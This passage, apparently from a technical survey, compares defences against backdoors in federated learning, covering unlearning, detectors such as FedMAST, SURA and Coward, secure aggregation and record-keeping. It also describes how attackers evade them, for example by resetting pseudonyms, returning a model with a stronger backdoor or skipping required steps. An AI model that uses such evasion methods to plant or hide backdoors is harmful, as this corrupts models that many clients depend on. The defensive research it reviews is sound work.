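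The other methods lost more than half of their accuracy on traffic signs, which may partly reflect poor tuning. Wehbi and colleagues took the 500 clean images from the test set, so if they also used those images to measure accuracy, the reported figures are slightly too high. When clients skipped the first search, accuracy fell to 38% according to the paper's text but to 69% according to its table.

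### Whether SCRUB-FL needs what it collects

SCRUB-FL doesn't require the server to store individual updates or know who the attackers are. It still needs information from training, because nobody could build the averaged generator from the final weights alone. Among the kinds of history described earlier, the generator is a summary. Since the server uses only the average of the clients' generators, secure aggregation should be able to hide each one, as it does each client's update.

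The experiments don't show how much this summary contributes. Wehbi and colleagues left out each of the two searches in turn, and the attack success rate stayed below 10% in every case, but they didn't try leaving out the generator. A server that trained the model only on the 500 clean images, or on those and random noise, might have achieved much of the same effect. If so, SCRUB-FL would be another way to repair a model with clean data, and it wouldn't need the information from training.

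If the generator does matter, a more serious problem is that the server can learn what the attacker's patch looks like only from the attackers' own generators, because honest clients' data don't contain it. Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow instructions, including training a generator on whatever the searches flag. They argue that attackers comply to avoid being detected and excluded, and that a client can't see which of its examples the software has flagged.

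Someone who controls a device can usually change the software on it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker already sends updates that no honest training would produce, and could just as easily train a generator on clean pictures. The averaged generator would then contain nothing about the trigger. An attacker could also train their generator on ordinary stop signs, hoping the server would make the model unsure about stop signs. Wehbi and colleagues tested none of these attacks, so their results apply to attackers who can tamper with the data on a device but not its software.

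Dividing a class into two clusters always produces a smaller one, even when an honest client's pictures are all clean. Most of the generators therefore learn to imitate unusual but harmless images, and the server trains the model to be less confident about similar ones. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, and it could be a particular problem for a hospital whose patients differ from those at other hospitals.

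### Asking a client to erase itself

In *Federated Unlearning*, a different paper from the one that introduced FedEraser, Halimi and colleagues have the departing client do the main part of the unlearning. They had in mind a hospital or bank that leaves a federation and wants the influence of its data removed from the model. Neither the server nor the clients need to store past updates.

In normal training, the client adjusts the model to reduce the loss on its own data. To unlearn, it does the reverse and makes the loss as large as possible. Without a limit this would ruin the model, because the loss can grow for ever. The client therefore has to stay close to a reference model:

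$$\max_{w}\ F_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w-w_{\text{ref}}\rVert \le \delta$$

$F_i$ is the average loss on the client's data, and $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of the other clients' latest models, which the client can compute by subtracting its own model from the global average. Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the typical distance between $w_{\text{ref}}$ and a random model. The client sends the resulting model to the server, and the remaining clients train it for a few more rounds.

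The researchers used backdoors to check that the method works. In one MNIST test with five clients, the one that later left had put a trigger on 66% of its images. After unlearning and one further round of training, clean accuracy was 95.3% and the trigger worked 11.4% of the time. Retraining from scratch needed more than five rounds to do as well. To reach 98.1% accuracy, the clients sent 167 megabytes of updates after unlearning, compared with 453 for retraining. The largest reduction on any dataset was 24-fold.

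In these tests, the client with the backdoor carried out the unlearning faithfully. A real attacker has no reason to do so. The remaining clients start from the model that the departing client returns, so an attacker could return one with a stronger backdoor. Checking the model's clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

The method makes more sense if the client is itself a victim. A hospital might discover that an intruder had tampered with its training images, or that a supplier had sold it a poisoned dataset. It would then want to remove the backdoor, and it would have the poisoned images needed to do so.

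### Checking the result

An operator who repairs a model without finding the trigger can't measure the attack success rate afterwards. The operator can scan the repaired model again, but scans tend to miss a backdoor that the repair has only weakened. The operator may therefore be unable to tell a successful repair from a partial one.

Retraining has less of this problem, because the operator's confidence in the new model comes from knowing who helped train it. FedRecover shares some of this advantage, since its model should be close to the retrained one. With both methods, the operator has to trust the list of attackers instead of a test.

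Even a perfect repair may not bring the attack success rate down to zero. In the *BackFed* experiments, patterns generated by the IBA attack fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. The attack had found patterns that the model already associated with the target class. Removing the attackers' influence wouldn't change that, so the right baseline for a repaired model is the same trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

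## Keeping records when individual updates are meant to be hidden

Tracing an attack with FLForensics, or rebuilding a model with FedEraser or FedRecover, requires the updates each client sent. In many federations, the server never has them. Secure aggregation is designed to hide them, and some wireless networks merge them before they reach the server.

### What a sum hides

In this invented example, three hospitals use the pairwise masks described earlier to send updates for a single weight.

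| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 4 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Masks | +50 − 20 | −50 + 70 | +20 − 70 | 0 |
| Message to the server | 34 | 19 | −47 | 6 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 6. But if the updates were 0, 0 and 6, and the masks 54, 20 and 73, the server would receive the same three messages, even though hospital C alone had moved the weight. Any three updates that add up to 6 fit the messages equally well, so storing the messages for years wouldn't help the server identify the real ones. It could work out C's update only if hospitals A and B colluded with it by revealing their updates, which it could then subtract from 6.

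Over-the-air aggregation gets a similar result from physics. All the devices transmit at once on the same frequency, and their radio waves add up at the server's antenna. Client $i$'s signal changes in strength by a factor $h_i$ on the way, so the client first divides its update $u_i$ by that factor. The server receives

$$y = \sum_i h_i\,\frac{u_i}{h_i} + \text{noise} = \sum_i u_i + \text{noise}$$

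This saves bandwidth, because a hundred devices need no more airtime than one. It also leaves no separate messages to unmask later. A malicious device can gain influence by transmitting more strongly than it should, and the server receives only a different total.

An attacker may know more about the updates than the server does. Wan and colleagues warn that compromised devices in a wireless network can overhear other participants' models, because radio signals are broadcast, and use them to craft a malicious model that escapes detection. Encryption would prevent this when devices transmit separately.

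A server that sees only sums of clients' updates can still run any test that needs only the combined model, including a trigger search or BaFFLe's vote. These tests matter more here than in an ordinary federation because the server can't screen updates as they arrive. For the same reason, it is harder to find which client planted a backdoor. Clients could attach cryptographic proofs that their updates follow certain rules, but *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) notes that such proofs can be too demanding for small devices. A proof that an update is small also wouldn't show that it contains no backdoor.

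### What a server can do with visible updates

Three recent defences examine individual updates or models before averaging, an ability that a federation gives up by hiding updates.

FedMAST, the detector from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, measures 22 features of each update, such as its size, its direction and how it is distributed over the layers. It compares them with the other updates in the round and with updates it accepted earlier. A separate check follows each client over time by keeping a moving average:

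$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,D_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,s$$

Here $s$ is a score for the structure of the client's latest update. The check catches clients that drift steadily in one direction by amounts too small to notice in any one round.

On CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients participating in each round, FedMAST held the average success rate of six attacks to 1.5%. It wrongly rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. These runs began with statistics from 50 attack-free rounds, which a real server may not have. Without that history, and with one attack starting in the first round, FedMAST accepted the malicious updates for two rounds and then rejected all 98 that followed.

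SURA, introduced in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026), checks one round at a time, using ten clean, labelled images held by the server. The server takes each client's model, blended slightly with the round's average, and trains it for 12 steps to do worse on those images. It then rejects clients whose models deteriorate unusually fast. Before measuring the deterioration, the server resets the running averages that batch normalisation uses to scale the network's internal signals, because these also shift during the 12 steps and would make the models harder to compare. SURA therefore applies only to networks with batch normalisation.

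With four attackers among 20 clients on CIFAR-100, SURA cut average attack success from 99.3% to 0.5% and wrongly rejected 1.65% of honest clients. When Kim, Cai and colleagues moved it to CIFAR-10 and a different network without adjusting settings, attack success averaged 26%. The ten images also have to stay secret, because an attacker who had them and could adjust both the size and direction of the update succeeded 95% of the time.

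With *Coward*, the server plants its own harmless backdoor, or watermark, in the global model before each round. It uses images unrelated to the clients' task, such as handwritten characters when the clients classify photographs. A second backdoor with a different target class tends to overwrite the first, so an attacker's training erases the watermark, while honest training mostly preserves it. The server excludes any client whose model recognises fewer than 5% of the watermarked images.

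In the main tests with one attacker, Coward caught over 95% of malicious updates and flagged fewer than 10.5% of honest ones. When 70% of the clients were attackers pursuing different targets, it caught 86% and flagged 15%. Attackers can try to guess the watermark's target class and preserve the watermark. Guessing a new class every round lowered the detection rate to 62.5%, but the backdoor then worked only 23% of the time. Coward could complicate a later test of the finished model, since a scan might find the server's own watermark.

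| Method | What the server must see | Images on the server |
|---|---|---|
| FedMAST | Every update, and which client sent it across rounds | None |
| SURA | Every update in the current round | Ten clean, labelled, secret images |
| Coward | Every client's model in the current round | Images from outside the clients' data |

Secure aggregation would block FedMAST, SURA and Coward, because all three need to see individual updates. But only FedMAST needs a history of the participants. SURA and Coward could delete each update as soon as they had checked it, so a federation that allows updates to be inspected but not stored could still use these two.

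### How much there is to store

An archive for tracing has to hold one update per client for every saved round. FLForensics used up to 150 saved rounds with 100 clients, or 15,000 updates. The totals in the table were not measured but calculated by multiplying that number by the size of one update.

| What clients send | One update | 15,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network with 270,000 weights, 4 bytes each | 1.1 MB | 16 GB |
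| Image classifier with 2.7 million weights, 4 bytes each | 11 MB | 160 GB |
| Adapter for a language model | 40 MB | 600 GB |
| Language model with 7 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 14 GB | 210 TB |

For small image models, an archive of saved rounds fits on an ordinary disk. For a full language model, it would be a serious expense. Fewer rounds may be enough, since Jia and colleagues traced the attackers just as well with 50 saved rounds as with 150 in one test, but 50 rounds of a full language model would still take 70 TB. A federation can avoid most of the problem by training only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that clients train while the main model stays fixed.

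### What an archive reveals, and for how long

Storing the updates is easier than keeping them private. A text model's update can show which words a user typed, and Nath and Kasyap cite attacks that recover training pictures from updates pixel by pixel. Such an attack typically searches for pictures that would have produced the same update from the same global model. An archive for FLForensics contains both the update and that model, so anyone who stole it could attempt the search. The search is harder when a client has trained on many pictures over many steps.

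Without an archive, an update is exposed only while the server handles it, so the server has to be honest and secure only for that short time. An archive leaves the update exposed to any later break-in and to future methods of reconstructing training data from updates. Deleting the archive while the model is still in service would defeat its purpose, because the misclassified input that starts a trace may turn up at any time during that period.

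A client may ask the operator to delete its updates before then. If it also wants its influence removed from the model, the operator has to do that before deleting any updates the removal method uses. FedEraser, for instance, uses the stored updates of the remaining clients, while subtraction uses those of the departing client. Deletion can also destroy evidence. A client with no stored updates gets an influence score of zero, so an attacker could avoid suspicion by requesting deletion. To prevent this, the operator could keep the updates under restricted access until the model is retired, if the law and the clients' agreement allow it.

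One hospital patient's records may have affected hundreds of updates, each also shaped by thousands of other patients' records. The operator can't remove one patient's influence from an update, so it can only delete all of those updates or none.

### Recognising the same client twice

A log of updates is useful for tracing only if the server can tell which updates came from the same client. FedMAST requires each client to keep the same pseudonym throughout training, but the server doesn't need to know the client's name.

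*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* tests how much it helps to follow clients over time. One attack aligns each layer of its update with honest updates. The client-history check flagged 89% of these malicious updates, while no other check flagged more than 1.8%. Without the client-history check, the share FedMAST caught fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and attack success rose from 1.2% to 24.1%.

The check starts only after a client's fifth appearance. An attacker could avoid it by registering under a new pseudonym after every four appearances. With ten of 100 clients selected per round, the attacker would need a new pseudonym about every 40 rounds. FedMAST leaves such identity resets to future work.

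Some federations make it harder than others to get a new identity. A hospital joins under a contract and can't easily come back as a different hospital. A phone app may accept any device that installs it, and Jia and colleagues consider attackers who inject fake clients as well as those who take over real ones. If a backdoor is traced to a fake client, the attacker can simply abandon the account. Stronger identity checks would help, but they also make it easier to connect each update to a person.

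Stable identities can also count against honest clients. In FedMAST's main experiments, five honest clients accounted for 6.5% of honest appearances but a third of the wrongful rejections. The method rejected 69% of their updates, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. The researchers looked for a cause in one of these experiments and found that the most affected clients' labels were no more lopsided than other clients' labels. A server that counted flags over many rounds would build up a long and convincing record against the same few innocent clients, because these errors would not average out.

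### Sums over small groups

A server can receive separate totals for several groups of clients without seeing any single update. Xhemrishi and colleagues' FedGT is based on pooled blood tests, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. In FedGT, the clients form overlapping groups, and the server receives a secure sum of each group's updates. The server then uses the pattern of suspicious sums to infer which clients are malicious.

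A simple version arranges nine clients in a three-by-three grid and treats each row and each column as a group. If only the second row and the third column look suspicious, the client where they cross is probably the attacker. With two attackers in different rows and columns, four clients lie at the crossings, and the group results don't show which two are the attackers.

Overlaps between groups can also expose a single client's update. If one group contained clients A, B and C and another contained A, B, C and D, the server could subtract the first sum from the second to get D's update. In the grid, every combination of the sums that doesn't cancel out entirely still mixes updates from at least three clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove in general that the smallest such mixture determines how much privacy remains.

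The FedGT experiments used 15 clients in eight groups of four, which gives each client the same privacy as secure aggregation among four. The server ran the group test once during training. On CIFAR-10, five attackers labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the model classified 38.4% of horses as deer. FedGT reduced this to 5.3% with a strict way of interpreting the test results and 18.6% with a less strict one. The strict one removed more of the honest clients, so overall accuracy fell from 78.1% with no defence to 76.5%.

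Uneven data made the trade-off worse. On a set of skin images with five attackers, the stricter version cut accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%. The method also fails if every group contains an attacker, because it then flags everyone.

These attacks were not backdoors with triggers, so the results are weaker evidence that FedGT can find such backdoors. To test a group, the server checked how well the combined model recognised the attacked class in 100 ordinary images. Mislabelled horses lower that accuracy, but a trigger backdoor would barely change it. FedGT can use any test of a combined model, so the server could run a trigger search on each group's model instead. At MM-BD's average of 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, testing eight groups would take under four minutes. But once the global model contains the backdoor, all eight group models start from that model and may all fail the test.

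Storing group sums instead of individual updates might avoid this problem. FLForensics multiplies each update by a gradient, and multiplying a sum of updates by that gradient gives the sum of the individual results. A server could therefore calculate an influence score for each group long after training and infer which clients were attackers from the pattern of scores. It would store eight sums per round instead of 15 updates. The clients would have to rescale their own updates first, since the server can't rescale individual updates within a sum, and dishonest clients might skip this step.

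Nath and Kasyap also compare sums over groups, using random groups of four or five clients that change every round. They add the updates using entangled quantum states and have tested the system only in simulation. Changing the groups would also be useful with ordinary secure aggregation. Suppose 100 clients are split into groups of five, the same client attacks every round, and a test always identifies the attacker's group. An honest client has about a 4% chance of being in that group in any one round, and about a one in 15,000 chance of being in it three rounds in a row. A log of group membership could therefore identify the attacker without any individual updates. Real tests make mistakes, so this would take more rounds, and each extra sum reveals a little more about the clients.

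Even with full secure aggregation, the server may have enough records for the rough trace described earlier, which checks participation logs for clients present whenever the backdoor grew stronger. If the server has a triggered input, it can find those rounds by running its past global models on that input. If the attack happened in a single round with ten participants, the trace would still leave ten suspects.

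### Sealed logs and smaller records

Another compromise is to keep a log of encrypted updates that the server can't read. The clients could split the key among, say, five organisations, any three of which could decrypt the log after an alarm. A malicious client might put a harmless update in the log and a poisoned one in the sum, so the server would need a cryptographic check that the two match. Decrypting the log would also expose honest clients' updates. The key holders could avoid this by computing the influence scores without decrypting the updates.

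False alarms are a particular problem for a sealed log because opening it reveals private updates. If 2% of models had a backdoor, as in the earlier example, nearly three out of four openings would be false alarms. A stricter rule would allow the log to be opened only after someone had confirmed a trigger. Over-the-air aggregation rules out a sealed log unless clients also send their updates separately and give up the saving in bandwidth.

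The server could also keep summaries of the updates. FedMAST's 28 measurements per update would take about 2 megabytes for 20,000 updates, compared with 220 gigabytes for the full updates of the 2.7-million-weight classifier. A thief could learn much less from the summaries. But the server has to see each update to measure it, so the summaries protect clients only after the measurements are taken. They also can't show which client taught the model to misclassify a particular input. By contrast, secure aggregation can hide each client's part of SCRUB-FL's averaged generator, but the average can't be used to identify any client.

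A random projection might preserve more of the information needed for tracing. It compresses an update into, for example, 10,000 numbers, each a random mixture of all the weights. From these the server can later estimate the product of the update and any gradient, with a typical error of about 1% of the product of their lengths. FLForensics relies on these products, and 15,000 compressed updates would take 600 megabytes regardless of model size. The error could still hide a weak attack, and an update that changes only a few weights, like the one from the text model, may be recoverable from its compressed form.

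All of these arrangements assume that the server keeps the record honestly, and a record held by a dishonest server can't show that the server itself planted the backdoor.
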